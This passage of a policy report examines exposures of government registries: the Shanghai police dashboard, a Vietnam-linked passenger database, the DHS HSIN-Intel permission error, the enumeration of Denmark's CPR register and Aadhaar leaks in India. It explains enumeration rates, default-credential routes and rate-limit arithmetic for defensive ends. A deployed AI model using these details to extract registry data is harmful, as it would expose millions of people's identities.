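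Alibaba's default was probably part of the cause, though. It gave the dashboard its public address, and LeakIX found that other Alibaba customers with old versions of the software had the same problem, which makes it less likely that the police were simply careless. If Alibaba built the system under the 2019 contract, it also did more than rent out server space. The police were still responsible, just as Sweden's Transport Agency was for what it let IBM's staff see, but Alibaba could have prevented the exposure more easily than anyone else.

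A Chinese researcher was unlikely to tell either of them about the open dashboard. Wuyun, a platform where researchers reported security flaws, had closed in 2016, and Hmaidi wrote that people who find a flaw in China have no safe way to report it. Insiders told Radio Free Asia that a programmer who accidentally exposes an access key can be arrested, so employees also have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

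Hmaidi and Arcesati thought the people in the database were unlikely to get redress either. They pointed out that China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to the police but has broad exemptions for law enforcement and state security.

### Open databases in 2026

Databases are still left open even though the software has improved. In 2026 Biometric Update described an Elasticsearch server that held about 677 million US identity records and required no login, though it ran a far newer version than the Shanghai database. It was not a government system, and each of the year's other large cases also has to be checked separately for a link to a government.

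The most registry-like of these databases held 220.8 million passenger and crew records from flights to, from or through Vietnam between January 2017 and April 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *Massive Vietnam-Linked APIS Database Exposes Passport and Flight Data* that the security group Kinryū Labs found the database and checked it against its own researchers' trips. The data came from an advance passenger information system, which airlines use to send travelers' details to a country's authorities before a flight. The records included passport numbers, dates of birth and seat numbers. Each record covers one person's journey, so frequent flyers appear many times.

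The database's direct address returned an error to outsiders, but a second route through a cloud service led to the same data and accepted *default credentials*, the user name and password a product ships with. These are often the same for every customer and printed in the manual, so they give little protection. Security Arsenal's *220 Million Traveler Records Exposed via Default Credentials on Vietnam-Linked APIS Database* (2026) noted that there was no software flaw to patch. Someone who uses a default password has technically got past a login, but the login is so weak that "exposure" describes the case better than "intrusion".

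Nobody has established who ran the database. Its internet addresses belonged to the telecoms company Viettel in Hanoi, and Kinryū Labs found no evidence that the airlines operated it. But the records came from many airlines, and the state is an obvious body to collect such data in one place. In its *Notification of Provision of Advance Passenger Information (API)* (2021), the Civil Aviation Authority of Viet Nam told airlines to submit passenger data through the Vietnam National Single Window, a government portal. The database was therefore most likely a state system or a contractor's copy, but this is an inference.

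It is also unclear whether anyone copied the passenger data, because the researchers at Kinryū Labs had no server logs. TechRadar's *Massive data breach sees 220 million traveler records exposed* reports no sign of the data on criminal markets. A scanning service had listed the server since 2022, though nobody knows when the passenger data became readable. Kinryū Labs reported the problem to the Vietnamese authorities and the airlines on June 3, and the database was secured by June 8 with help from Singapore Airlines.

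CitySourced, a service residents use to report problems to their local governments, has a firmer link to government. *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found about 42 million documents and nearly 450,000 files in a database with no password or encryption. Some of the files recorded complaints and code violations, with the names and addresses of the people who had reported them. Someone could use these files to find out, for example, which neighbor had complained about their building work.

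Granicus, which owns CitySourced, confirmed the problem and told Quinlan that it had fixed the fault in August, notified affected customers and found no sign that anyone else had accessed the data. It did not explain what had left the database open or how many customers the fault affected. A contractor to local governments certainly held these records, but they were the files of many separate cities, not a national registry.

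The case involving by far the most people has the weakest link to a government. In November, Greg Pollock of the security company UpGuard reported an open server with at least 840 million distinct Chinese ID numbers, about eight times as many as SpyCloud had counted in the Shanghai copy. *Two Unsecured Databases Exposed 3.5 Billion Passwords, IDs and School Records* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server also contained 300 million phone numbers and about 11 million school enrollment records. UpGuard believes somebody had combined data from identity registration, schools, telecoms and payment systems into an illicit lookup service. Pollock could not identify the operator, and the server went offline during the investigation, apparently after a destructive attack.

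Some of those ID numbers may well have come from state databases, but there is no evidence that a government ran the server. Headlines such as Holt's (2026) *Researchers find 3.6 billion usernames, passwords and documents in unsecured databases* made the find harder to interpret by adding it to an unrelated collection of stolen passwords. On January 1 of the same year, Diachenko had already discovered 8.73 billion Chinese records on another server, which stayed open for more than three weeks, according to Information Age.

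### A permission that let everyone in

A system that is closed to the internet can still let some of its users see information they shouldn't. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a network on which federal, state and local officials, companies and foreign partners share sensitive but unclassified information. One part, HSIN-Intel, holds intelligence reports for vetted government intelligence staff. Although HSIN-Intel is not a registry, any registry with several groups of users depends on the same kind of permissions to limit what each group can see.

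On March 15, 2023, a contract developer who did not know the system fixed a warning banner about permissions by changing the library's access group from a limited list to "everyone". Every user of the wider network could then open the reports until May 11, according to the inquiry report attached to Wainstein's *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (2024).

Because DHS had usage records, it could determine that users without approval had opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times. Federal users accounted for 437 of those views, state and local users for 524, private-sector users for 518 and non-US citizens for 46. They could not download or save the reports, but they could have photographed the screen. Most of the government users could have applied for access, so many of the views were less serious than the total suggests.

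The public learned of this only in September 2025, when WIRED reported on a memo that the Brennan Center for Justice had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) repeats WIRED's statement that "thousands" of users had access, which is the number of people who could have looked. The figure of 1,525 counts viewings, so the number of people who looked may be smaller.

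The department's privacy office at first rated the impact as minimal to low. According to the inquiry, it evidently had not reviewed any of the reports, because it believed that only the account holders' own data was affected. Oversight staff then reviewed all 439 reports and found information about US persons or organizations in 29, of which 13 named individuals. One report had an attachment with a law enforcement officer's home address and the names, birth dates and addresses of family members.

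Hackers broke into the network in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*. This was a different kind of failure, which correct permissions alone would not necessarily have prevented.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

A configuration check is a program that compares a system's settings with a list of rules, such as "no database may have a public address". Some checks read the settings through the owner's cloud account, while others contact the owner's addresses from outside, as a stranger's scanner would.

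| Wrong setting | What a check needs to catch it | How the fault can escape |
|---|---|---|
| A public dashboard without a login, as in Shanghai | The owner's cloud settings or a list of its addresses | Nobody has put that dashboard on the list |
| Default credentials, as in the Vietnam-linked database | A test of the maker's password on every route into the system | The check tries only the main address, which returns an error |
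| An access group set to "everyone", as at DHS | A record of who is supposed to have access | "Everyone" is the correct setting for other parts of the same system |

Shanghai's mistake was the easiest of the three to detect. LeakIX observed that on July 1, 2022, after the sale had become public, Alibaba shut down or made private all the dashboards running the same version, so it could evidently find them all. The oldest one in LeakIX's records had been exposed since December 2020, and with a routine check Alibaba could have closed it a year and a half earlier.

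Keeping a complete list of systems is harder than checking the ones on it. Cassius Edison of Closed Door Security told TechRadar that many organizations do not know every system they run, and advised them to bring in outside testers. Test copies, old backups and servers at a contractor are easy to leave off such a list. Continuous monitoring does not solve this by itself. Granicus told Quinlan that it monitors its systems around the clock, yet Fowler could still read the CitySourced database from outside.

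A team studying how customers used the library noticed DHS's error on May 9, nearly eight weeks after the change. An automatic alert that goes off when a restricted group suddenly gains many members would probably have caught it the same day. Checks that rely on labels would have been less useful, because 12 of the reports that named US persons lacked the proper marking for personal information.

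Checks also have to be frequent. If attackers can find an open database within hours, a weekly scan may leave them several days to copy it, and closing the dashboard afterwards does not remove their copies. Automated scans also can't determine whether a setting is a mistake. Troia thought the Shanghai police had either forgotten about their dashboard or left it open on purpose because that made it easier to use. If they left it open on purpose, they would already have known what a warning would report.

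## Access granted to outside companies: Denmark's population register

In September 2026 someone copied about 8.8 million records from Denmark's population register. The thief used the access of a small company that had permission to look people up, and did not need an open database or an administrator's account. The register processed the thief's queries like the company's own, and no limit stopped the account from making more than 14 million of them in ten days.

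### How a company looks someone up

Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) gives each person a ten-digit number for life. It holds about 11 million records in a country of about 6 million residents because it also keeps the records of people who have died or moved abroad (Constantin 2026, *‘A deeply serious incident’*).

Suppose Ilse Marten, the van owner, lived in Denmark and moved without telling her insurer. To look up her new address, the insurer needs an account with the register and a legal basis, which section 38 of the Danish Civil Registration System Act provides for private companies with a legitimate interest. Its staff enter Ilse's CPR number through the company's account, and the register returns her current name and address. The register's administrators later bill the insurer for each lookup.

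In October 2026, 1,039 companies had this kind of access. They included financial firms, telecoms companies, law firms, trade unions and insurers, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026). The administrators know which company is making a query, but rely on the company to know which person is making it.

### Guessing the numbers

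Enumeration means extracting a database by trying identifiers one after another through a permitted lookup. The insurer looks up the number of a customer it already has. A thief uses a program to try numbers that may belong to nobody, moving on to the next whenever the lookup finds nothing. When the register returns a record, the thief has a valid number and the name and address attached to it.

Whether this is practical depends on how many guesses fail. A CPR number begins with the person's date of birth (Martin, 2026, *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people*). A century has about 36,525 dates, and each leaves four digits to guess. That makes about 365 million possible numbers for 11 million records, so about one guess in 33 would succeed. If all ten digits were random, there would be 10 billion possibilities, and about one guess in 900 would succeed.

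A program could raise its success rate to roughly one in three by trying only numbers that satisfy an arithmetic rule designed to catch typing errors. Most older CPR numbers satisfy it, but only about one candidate in eleven does. In September about three lookups in five returned a record, so the program probably also skipped numbers that the register was unlikely to have issued.

### Ten days in September

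The thief had access for 21 days and 17 hours from September 10, according to documents obtained by the broadcaster TV 2 and summarized in *Nye detaljer i CPR-drama* (Jæger, 2026). Some reports give ten days rather than 21 because the register's office believed the misuse had stopped on September 20.

Constantin reports that in those ten days the company's account made well over 14 million lookup attempts, of which 8.8 million returned a record. That is more than 1.4 million attempts a day, or about 16 a second. At that speed, someone who knew only a person's date of birth could try all 10,000 possible numbers in about ten minutes.

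Nobody noticed the copying until the evening of Friday, October 2, twelve days after the lookups ended, when the administrators drew up the company's invoice. Mikkel Leihardt, a department head at the ministry responsible for the register, told reporters that the very large amount had drawn attention to the activity. The fee exposed the copying by accident, and without it the copying might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

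The ministry determined the extent of the copying over the weekend, and police visited the company on Saturday evening to secure evidence. The Data Protection Agency, notified on Sunday, described a very large number of automated searches for valid CPR numbers. The public learned of it on Monday. Christina Egelund, the minister for research, education and digitalization, agreed that the activity should have triggered warnings. B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026) reports that she admitted the safeguards on this type of access had not been solid enough.

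The register's count of successful lookups confirms that records were copied, but exactly what each record contained is less clear. CPR-kontoret's *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026), the register office's announcement, lists names, addresses and CPR numbers, followed by "etc." The register also holds information on civil status, family relationships, citizenship, guardianship and membership of the national church, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister efter orientering* (2026). Leihardt said the thief had mainly obtained names and addresses, according to B.T.'s *CPR-læk blev opdaget på grund af dyr faktura* (2026).

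CPR-kontoret added that the thief had not obtained the names and addresses of people who had registered to have those details protected. That statement would be true even if the lookups had confirmed which CPR numbers belonged to those people.

### Was the password really "123456"?

On October 8 the newspaper Politiken published an interview with an anonymous hacker who claimed responsibility. The hacker said they got in with the leaked password of a former employee of a small company, and that the password was "123456". Politiken gave a file of CPR numbers from the hacker to Emil Hørning, a specialist at the security company Defend Denmark, who thought the hacker's account was probably true, according to B.T.'s *It-kriminel hævder at stå bag CPR-angreb* (2026).

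The next day Pays, a two-person IT company in Odense, confirmed that it was the company involved. Politiken then examined the leaked login data that the hacker claimed to have used. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that at least three Pays profiles, including the administrator's, had the password "123456".

The evidence for the password is therefore strong, but Pays has not confirmed it, and its director did not answer Politiken's questions about security. A leaked list also only shows the passwords at the time it leaked, and they may have been different in September.

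Jens Myrup Pedersen, a professor at Aarhus University, told Politiken that there was really no security at all, just an open door (quoted in Colliander, 2026, *Lösenordet ”123456” orsakar Danmarks största dataläcka någonsin*). But if the hacker's account is right, the choice of password may have mattered less than the fact that it still worked, since a longer password can leak too. Pays could have prevented this break-in by closing the account when the employee left, or by also requiring a one-time code.

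The hacker reached the register through a website belonging to Pays, using a program that two experts consulted by Politiken judged to be AI-written. The hacker denied having strong technical skills and claimed that any AI model from the past year could have written the program. A mistake in the code made it search for people born in 1877 instead of 1977. The file that Politiken received contains nobody born in 1977, which is good evidence that this program produced it. The program's total of 8,749,975 numbers also fits the official figure.

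Nobody had to break into the register, because the account already had the access that was used. The administrators were responsible for how much access it had. The Pays case was an intrusion because a stranger had to log in as somebody else.

The hacker told Politiken that there were no plans to sell or publish the numbers. Nobody can verify this, and the Danish authorities did not rely on it. Laila Reenberg, the head of the civil protection agency, announced that a CPR number could no longer be used to identify anyone. B.T.'s *Styrelse opfordrer til øget kontrol efter CPR-sag* (2026) reports that the agency recommends checking identity in other ways, such as through MitID, Denmark's digital ID, or by having the person show identification in person.

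Colliander reports that pharmacies tightened their checks before handing out medicine. By October 7 more than 970,000 people had registered a credit warning to guard against loans being taken out in their name, up from just under 250,000 a week earlier. These precautions were a burden caused by the copying, but they are not evidence that anyone had committed fraud with the data.

### A warning letter to 1,039 companies

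On October 9 the ministry wrote to all 1,039 companies with access, reminding them that they must have someone responsible for security and must continually check their employees' access to the register's data.

Such a letter may get some old accounts closed, but it relies on a large group of companies to keep their accounts secure. If each of the 1,039 companies independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of its account in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 percent. The real probability is unknown, and a two-person firm is probably a worse risk than a bank. Someone with an account can also misuse it deliberately, as sellers of operator access to India's Aadhaar system did. The register therefore has to withstand the loss of an account.

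### What a daily cap would have done

A rate limit is a cap on how many lookups one account may make in a given time. The number of days needed to copy a register under a daily cap is

days = records ÷ (success rate × daily cap × number of accounts)

In the Danish case, a thief with a success rate of 0.63 would need about 14 million lookups to copy all 8.8 million records. With a cap of, say, 1,000 lookups a day on a single account, that would take about 14,000 days, or 38 years. Many of the addresses would be out of date long before the thief finished.

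If a hypothetical register held 5,000 facilities and the thief already knew their identifiers, perhaps from a public list of permits, every lookup would succeed, and the same cap would delay a full copy by only five days.

| Limits on the thief | Danish register, 14 million lookups | Invented register, 5,000 lookups |
|---|---|---|
| One account, no cap, September's speed | 10 days | About 5 minutes |
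| One account, 1,000 lookups a day | 38 years | 5 days |
| Ten accounts, 1,000 lookups a day each | 3.8 years | Less than a day |
| One account, 20 lookups a day | About 1,900 years | 250 days |

Rate limits protect large registers far better than small ones. A thousand lookups expose at most about 0.01 percent of the Danish register, but a fifth of the invented one. A small register therefore needs a much lower cap. At 14 lookups a day, copying the whole invented register would take about a year. That limit might work if each user normally looks up one or two facilities, but an inspector responsible for a whole region would reach it on the first morning and soon ask for an exemption.

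A single daily limit on lookups would not suit every company. An insurer with a million customers may have good reasons to make far more than 1,000 a day, while Pays probably did not. The administrators could have based each company's limit on its earlier invoices. They could also have required payment in advance, so that lookups stopped when the money ran out.

The table also shows why a cap on each account is not enough. A thief who controlled ten accounts could work ten times as fast. With all 1,039 accounts, the September lookups would have taken about two weeks even under a cap of 1,000 a day per account, so the administrators also need to monitor the total number of lookups across accounts.

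### The alarm that worked in November

After the September copying, the administrators introduced automatic monitoring of lookups. On November 23, they discovered that someone had again gained unauthorized access, this time to the records of 11,000 people. The ministry said the new monitoring stopped the intrusion, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Endnu et CPR-læk med 11.000 personer er blevet opdaget* (2026).

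The next day police arrested an 18-year-old man at his parents' home south of Aarhus. They seized computers and a phone, charged him with unauthorized access to someone else's data system and released him soon after, as B.T.'s *Hjemmeboende 18-årig sigtes for ulovligt at hente 11.000 CPR-numre* (2026) reports. The charge concerns the 11,000 records and is not a finding of guilt. The reports of his arrest do not connect him with the September copying, which police were still investigating.

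The November loss was about one eight-hundredth of September's, a large improvement, although the thief may also have wanted fewer records. How quickly the monitoring reacted depends on the speed of the lookups. At September's pace, 11,000 records would have taken about 18 minutes, but a slower program could have been running for days.

This result is less reassuring for a small register. An alarm that stops a thief after 11,000 records would be useless for a register of 5,000, because the thief would have copied every record before it went off. A small register needs an alarm that responds, for example, when an account suddenly makes five times its usual number of lookups or reads a large share of the register, rather than when it reaches a large absolute number.

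Failed lookups are another useful warning sign. More than 5 million of September's attempts returned nothing. A company looking up its own customers will occasionally mistype a number, but it has no reason to look up millions of people who don't exist. An alert on the share of failed lookups could have caught the program within minutes. It would not catch a thief who already had a list of valid numbers, though, and anyone with a copy of the September file now has such a list.

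### Narrower access and random numbers

Constantin reports that the ministry's terms already allowed a company to look up only people it had identified individually in advance. Pays's account received records on 8.8 million people, so the software evidently did not enforce this rule.

To enforce it, each company would have to give the register a list of its customers or members, and the register would answer queries only about them. A stolen account would then expose only the people on the list. This would also work for a small register, because it limits which records a thief can read, not only how fast. But companies gain customers every day, and if anyone using the account can add names to the list, a thief can too. Somebody else would have to approve the additions, or at least check a sample. The lists would also be sensitive, since a trade union, for example, would have to give the state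 the names of its members.

A simpler rule would require the company to submit a name with each number, and the register would return the address only if the two matched. The insurer knows both for every customer, but a program that guesses numbers would also have to guess the names.

Denmark could also issue numbers that are much harder to guess. If each of the 11 million records had a random 16-digit number, a thief would need about 900 million guesses to find one, which would take nearly two years at September's speed. Changing the numbers would be a large undertaking, because hospitals, banks and public offices all use the existing ones. Egelund said in October that it was too early to tell whether anyone would need a new number. If the new numbers also began with the birth date, the copied ones would become less useful, but a thief could guess the new ones in the same way.

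Random identifiers help only while they stay hidden. A van displays its number plate wherever it goes, and a power station's name is on the sign at the gate. If outsiders can easily identify the people or things in a register, protection has to come from limits on the accounts. How tight those limits could be in a compute registry would depend on who needed to query it.

### The case for easy exchange

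Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told Martin that the copying showed the inherent risk of giving private companies direct access to a centralized national database. Withdrawing that access would be the obvious remedy. When the ministry announced the November incident, Egelund promised tighter security and stricter requirements for access, but also argued that society and citizens benefit greatly from being able to exchange some information relatively easily. The ministry expected to finish reviewing the whole system before Christmas.

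Egelund has a point, because if companies could not look up addresses, people who moved would have to notify every bank, insurer and union themselves, and some letters about money or insurance would go to strangers. Companies might also keep larger files of their own or buy addresses from brokers, and the register's administrators would control neither. But these benefits come from looking up people a company actually deals with. Letting Pays find a customer's address in a second is enough to provide them, so they don't justify letting its account be used to look up 1.4 million people a day.

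## Copies held by other agencies: India's Aadhaar numbers

Caps and alarms like Denmark's protect a record only when people read it through the register, not when they read a copy on another organization's server. Thousands of Indian welfare schemes, companies and public offices use Aadhaar identity numbers, and many keep them in their own files. Most known leaks of Aadhaar numbers came from those files rather than the national database.

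### One number in many files

Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, had about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar's central database. Residents enroll with their name, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. UIDAI compares the fingerprints and iris scans with everyone else's to prevent anyone from enrolling twice, then issues a random 12-digit number that the person keeps for life.

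Suppose Meera Joshi applies for a pension. The pension office sends her Aadhaar number to the Authority with her fingerprint or a one-time code from her phone, and the Authority confirms they match. In a fuller version of the service, called e-KYC (for "know your customer"), the Authority also sends back her name, address and photograph. The office then stores her number with her bank account details, so the government can pay her directly and notice if she claims twice.

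Adding Aadhaar numbers to an existing file in this way is called *seeding*, and the Authority encouraged it. More than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services now use Aadhaar, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026).

The central database holds little about Meera apart from her biometrics. UIDAI's *Aadhaar for delivery of various Government services* (2018) lists religion, caste, income, medical history and profession among the things the agency does not collect. A welfare office that keeps a copy of her Aadhaar number may also record several of these, along with her bank account and payments, so its file can reveal more about her than the central record does.

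### Four portals and 130 million numbers

In spring 2017 Sinha and Kodali, two researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organization, looked for government websites that displayed Aadhaar numbers next to bank details. They documented four in *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)* (2017). On each, a visitor could click through from a public page of statistics to lists of named people.

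| Portal | Totals the portal displayed | How a visitor could get the details |
|---|---|---|
| National pension programme | 15.9 million Aadhaar numbers, 9.4 million bank accounts and 1.5 million post office accounts | Downloadable lists, or masked pages that opened when the visitor changed "nologin" to "login" in the web address |
| National rural employment scheme | 109.6 million Aadhaar numbers, 82.4 million bank accounts and 7.9 million post office accounts | Links from payment reports down to a list for each village council |
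| Andhra Pradesh state's portal for the same employment scheme | 11.3 million Aadhaar numbers and 7.7 million bank accounts | Links from payment reports, as on the national portal |
| Andhra Pradesh's insurance scheme for informal workers | 20.6 million registered workers | Pages with partly masked numbers, beside database files that undid the masking |

Sinha and Kodali estimated that the four portals had disclosed 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers. They relied on totals that the portals displayed rather than counting the numbers themselves. The two national portals account for 125.6 million Aadhaar numbers, and all four add up to about 157 million people or numbers. The Aadhaar estimate lies between these sums, perhaps to allow for people who appear on more than one portal, but the study does not show the calculation. Bank and post office accounts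 on the two national portals come to 101.2 million, so the bank account estimate probably includes about 9 million post office accounts.

These totals are the numbers of records the departments held, and the researchers downloaded only enough to demonstrate the problem. The exposure is well documented, with screenshots of every step, but its exact size is uncertain. Nobody has shown that a criminal copied the lists, but search engines had indexed a significant part of them, so a stranger could have come across them without looking for a government portal.

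Masking gave little protection because departments did it inconsistently, with some pages hiding the first four digits of a number and others the middle four. If one site shows a person's number as XXXX 5678 9012 and another shows it as 1234 XXXX 9012, anyone who can match the two entries by name and village can recover all twelve digits.

### Publishing the numbers on purpose

The first version of the study used the word "leaks" 22 times. Two weeks later Sinha and Kodali replaced it with "public disclosure", because journalists had taken "leaks" to mean that someone had breached the portals' security. The departments had published the lists deliberately, in the name of transparency. They had not treated the numbers as confidential, so they did not protect the lists with a password.

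Some of this information is worth publishing, because residents can check a village's list of paid workers for people who don't exist or neighbors who never received the money. They need names, days worked and amounts to do this, but Aadhaar and bank account numbers add almost nothing. The portals probably included those numbers because they also tracked each district's progress with seeding, which a simple count would have shown.

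Publishing the numbers was illegal, because section 29(4) of the Aadhaar Act prohibits it without the holder's permission. Sinha and Kodali point out that India's Right to Information Act did not require it.

The downloadable lists were closer to deliberate publication than the pension portal's masked pages were. Whoever masked those pages evidently meant to hide the numbers but did it badly, so that part of the exposure was a technical fault. An automatic check will pass a page that is supposed to be public, so preventing the exposure in the lists would have required someone to read the columns and ask why each one was there.

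Deliberate publication is at least easy to reverse. The researchers notified the departments, and although none had replied, every department had masked or removed the data by the time the study appeared on May 1, 2017.

The problem extended beyond the four portals. In response to a Right to Information Act request, the Authority confirmed that 210 central and state government websites had exposed personal details, including Aadhaar numbers. IAPP's *UIDAI confirms 210 government websites involved in data breach* notes that the government had not disclosed how long the data had been exposed or how many people were affected.

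### A login for 500 rupees

The best-known Aadhaar case began inside the Authority's own system. In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for The Tribune, contacted an anonymous seller on WhatsApp and paid 500 rupees, about 6.50 euros. Twenty minutes after her first message, she had a user name and password that identified her as an "Enrolment Agency Administrator". When she entered an Aadhaar number, the portal returned the name, address, photograph, phone number and email address linked to it. For another 300 rupees, she got software to print the person's Aadhaar card.

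The sellers had apparently targeted more than 300,000 village operators who had once enrolled people in Aadhaar and had recently lost that work. Khaira reported that more than 100,000 of them were suspected of buying access, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for her own purchase. A senior official at the Authority's regional office told her that only he and the director-general should have had such a login in Punjab, and called any other access "a major national security breach".

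The Authority's headquarters called the article misreporting. But International Business Times' *Over 1 billion Aadhaar details reportedly sold* (2018) quotes the Authority's admission that some people had misused a search facility for officials who help residents recover lost enrollment details. The Authority therefore disputed the word "breach" more than the facts. It also filed a police complaint against Khaira and The Tribune, with allegations that included impersonation and cheating. Reporters Without Borders' *Indian reporter charged after exposing trafficking in confidential data* (2018) called for the complaint to be withdrawn.

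This route resembles the misuse of lawful lookups in Denmark, except that in India people sold the access. Neither removing lists from websites nor encrypting the pension office's file would have stopped it.

### The gas company's open link

In March 2018 the technology site ZDNet reported that a state-owned utility had an unprotected link to Aadhaar holders' names, numbers and bank details. The link was an *endpoint*, a web address where one program answers another's queries. Karan Saini, the researcher who found it, said anyone could locate it in less than 20 minutes, according to Arab News' *Indian agency denies reported security lapse in ID card project* (2018).

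The Authority called the story baseless and considered suing. According to The Wire, ZDNet's editor-in-chief replied that the site had spent weeks verifying the facts and trying to alert the Authority, and that nobody had acted until after publication.

They also disagreed about whose data the link exposed. The Authority argued in a statement that even if the story were true, it would concern only the utility's database of its own customers (reproduced in News Nation, *UIDAI issues official statement on data breach*, 2018). Saini said that the link affected everyone with an Aadhaar number, whether or not they were customers. If Saini was right, the link must have led to some larger database than the utility's customer file. The published accounts don't settle which of them was right.

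The utility was Indane, a supplier of cooking gas, according to Scroll.in's *Aadhaar leak*. In 2019 Indane exposed data again, through a part of its website meant for dealers. Google had indexed the pages, and visitors could open them without a user name or password. This time the data clearly came from a downstream copy. Baptiste Robert, an outside researcher from France who also uses the name Elliot Alderson, estimated that about 6.8 million customers were affected. Biometric Update's *State gas company leaks millions of Aadhaar numbers in second breach* reports that Robert published the details four days after notifying the company, which had not responded.

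Also that year, the eastern state of Jharkhand failed to password-protect a website that recorded government workers' attendance. The pages displayed the names, job titles and partial phone numbers of 166,000 workers. Whoever built the site had also used each worker's Aadhaar number as the file name of their photograph, according to Inc42's *Aadhaar Details Of Govt Workers In Jharkhand ‘Leaked’*, so an inspector who checked only the visible text would have missed the numbers.

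### Health records and a bank's email

The evidence is thinner for the large leaks of 2023. In June a Telegram bot returned real personal details of people who had registered for Covid vaccination, including the number of the identity document they had used. The source of the data remained in dispute. The health ministry denied that anyone had breached CoWIN, its vaccination platform, and a junior minister for electronics said the bot seemed to draw on data stolen earlier.

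In October the security company Resecurity reported that someone was asking $80,000 for 815 million records with Indians' Aadhaar and passport details. Resecurity found valid Aadhaar numbers in a sample. As in Shanghai, this suggests that some of the records were real, but the total is only the seller's claim. Indian media linked the data to Covid tests and the Indian Council of Medical Research.

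In the most recent case, in July 2026, the state-owned Bank of Baroda confirmed that someone had got into an employee's email account and accessed "certain data", but said that its core banking systems remained secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bank of Baroda Flags Data Breach After Employee Email Compromised* (2026). A hacking group called TripleX claimed to have published customers' details. The Week's *Did hackers leak 1 TB of Bank of Baroda customer data* (2026) reports that the suspected contents include application forms, photographs and Aadhaar details, but the bank has not confirmed this.

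If the list is right, the Aadhaar details were in the mailbox because customers had submitted them with their applications. In that case, the email account held a copy of registry data that the Authority would not have thought of as a copy, and the bank's database staff probably wouldn't have either.

### "No breach of the central database"

The Authority has consistently denied any breach of its database. It did so in March 2017, before the study of the four portals appeared (Makkar, 2017, *No data breach, Aadhaar transfer saved Rs 50,000 cr*). The government repeated the denial to parliament on December 17, 2025, saying there had been no breach of card holders' data "from the UIDAI database" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Akshita Singh of Business Standard reported the minister's answer as referring to the "core" database.

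This may well be true of the central store of fingerprints and iris scans. No public evidence shows that an outsider has copied it. The Authority's chief executive said in 2018 that the biometric store was not connected to the internet. Sinha and Kodali agreed "completely" that nobody had breached the central database, and objected when the press reported otherwise. The Authority is also right that a security flaw in a gas company's website is the gas company's fault. It pointed out that the company's files also contained bank account numbers, and asked whether every bank in India had therefore been breached.

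The Authority's claim is much harder to defend for the names, addresses and photographs that Khaira could look up. Khaira, an outsider, had bought a working login to a search facility for officials, which the US government's broad definition would count as a breach. The claim is true only if "breach" means breaking into the central database or stealing biometrics. The Quint's *Why is UIDAI so confused on whether Aadhaar database was breached* (2018) noted that the denial seemed inconsistent with the police complaint that followed it.

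A leak from the pension office exposes Meera's Aadhaar number just as a leak from the central database would, because both hold the same number and she keeps it for life. Someone who copies the pension file also learns where she banks, which they could not learn from the central database.

The Authority's better argument is that an Aadhaar number is not a secret. Its 2018 statement said that a transaction also requires a fingerprint, an iris scan or a one-time code, so nobody can take money with the number alone. The argument holds when those checks take place. But many people accept a printed card without checking it against the database, and *The Aadhaar Card Cybersecurity Issues with India's Biometric Experiment*, from the Jackson School of International Studies, points out that a card used this way is easy to fake. Khaira mentioned that police had arrested a man the month before for withdrawing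 someone else's money with a fake card. Sinha and Kodali worried more about telephone fraud, because a caller who already knows someone's Aadhaar and account numbers can convincingly pose as their bank.

Both risks are real, but none of these sources links any fraud to a particular exposure, so the harm done by the four portals is unknown.

In July 2018 R. S. Sharma, the Authority's first director-general and by then head of the telecoms regulator, published his own Aadhaar number on Twitter to try to show that it was harmless. People soon posted personal information about him. UIDAI (2018) denied that they had used the number to get it, and called its database "totally safe". Much of the information could have come from an ordinary web search. The experiment was a poor test either way, because a prominent official is far easier to look up than a farm worker whose name appears online only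 in a list of wages.

### What the national audit found

The Authority's own regulations require it to supervise many of the organizations that hold copies, so it shares responsibility for those copies. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2022), the country's national auditor, examined how well the Authority had supervised these organizations, mainly for the years 2014 to 2019.

Organizations that send identity checks to the Authority must have their systems audited every year. In 2018–19, 106 of 204 had done so, and the Authority had itself audited only eight, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*. The share audited by their own auditors had risen from about 35 percent to 52 percent in two years, but only because the total number of organizations had dropped from 355 to 204. The number audited had fallen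 from 121 to 106. In its reply to the auditor, the Authority cited the rising percentage as a steady improvement in compliance.

In July 2017 the Authority also ordered everyone who stored Aadhaar numbers to move them into an "Aadhaar data vault", a separate and restricted store inside the organization's own systems. It did not specify how strong the encryption had to be. It also did not independently verify that the vaults existed, relying instead on the audit reports that many organizations were not producing.

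The auditor also found a gap in the assurances about biometrics. Until April 2018, some organizations used fingerprint readers that did not encrypt the scan inside the device, so the software that received the scan might have been able to store it. The Authority had demanded audits of that software by the end of March 2017 but received none in time. It processed about 3.85 billion e-KYC transactions in the following year. There is no evidence that anyone stored fingerprints this way, but the Authority could not rule it out, and even a perfectly secure central database would not have ruled it out.

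The auditor recommended suspending organizations that skip their audits and having the Authority audit every organization within three years. The Authority accepted the three-year cycle, subject to delays from the pandemic. By December 2025 it had hired an independent audit agency to draw up a framework for the whole Aadhaar system and oversee compliance. The Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Deactivates 2.5 Crore Aadhaar IDs Of Deceased Persons, Parliament Told* reports that officials now list encrypted vaults among the safeguards. The vaults are an improvement if someone inspects them, and inspections were missing in 2019.

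### What later laws changed

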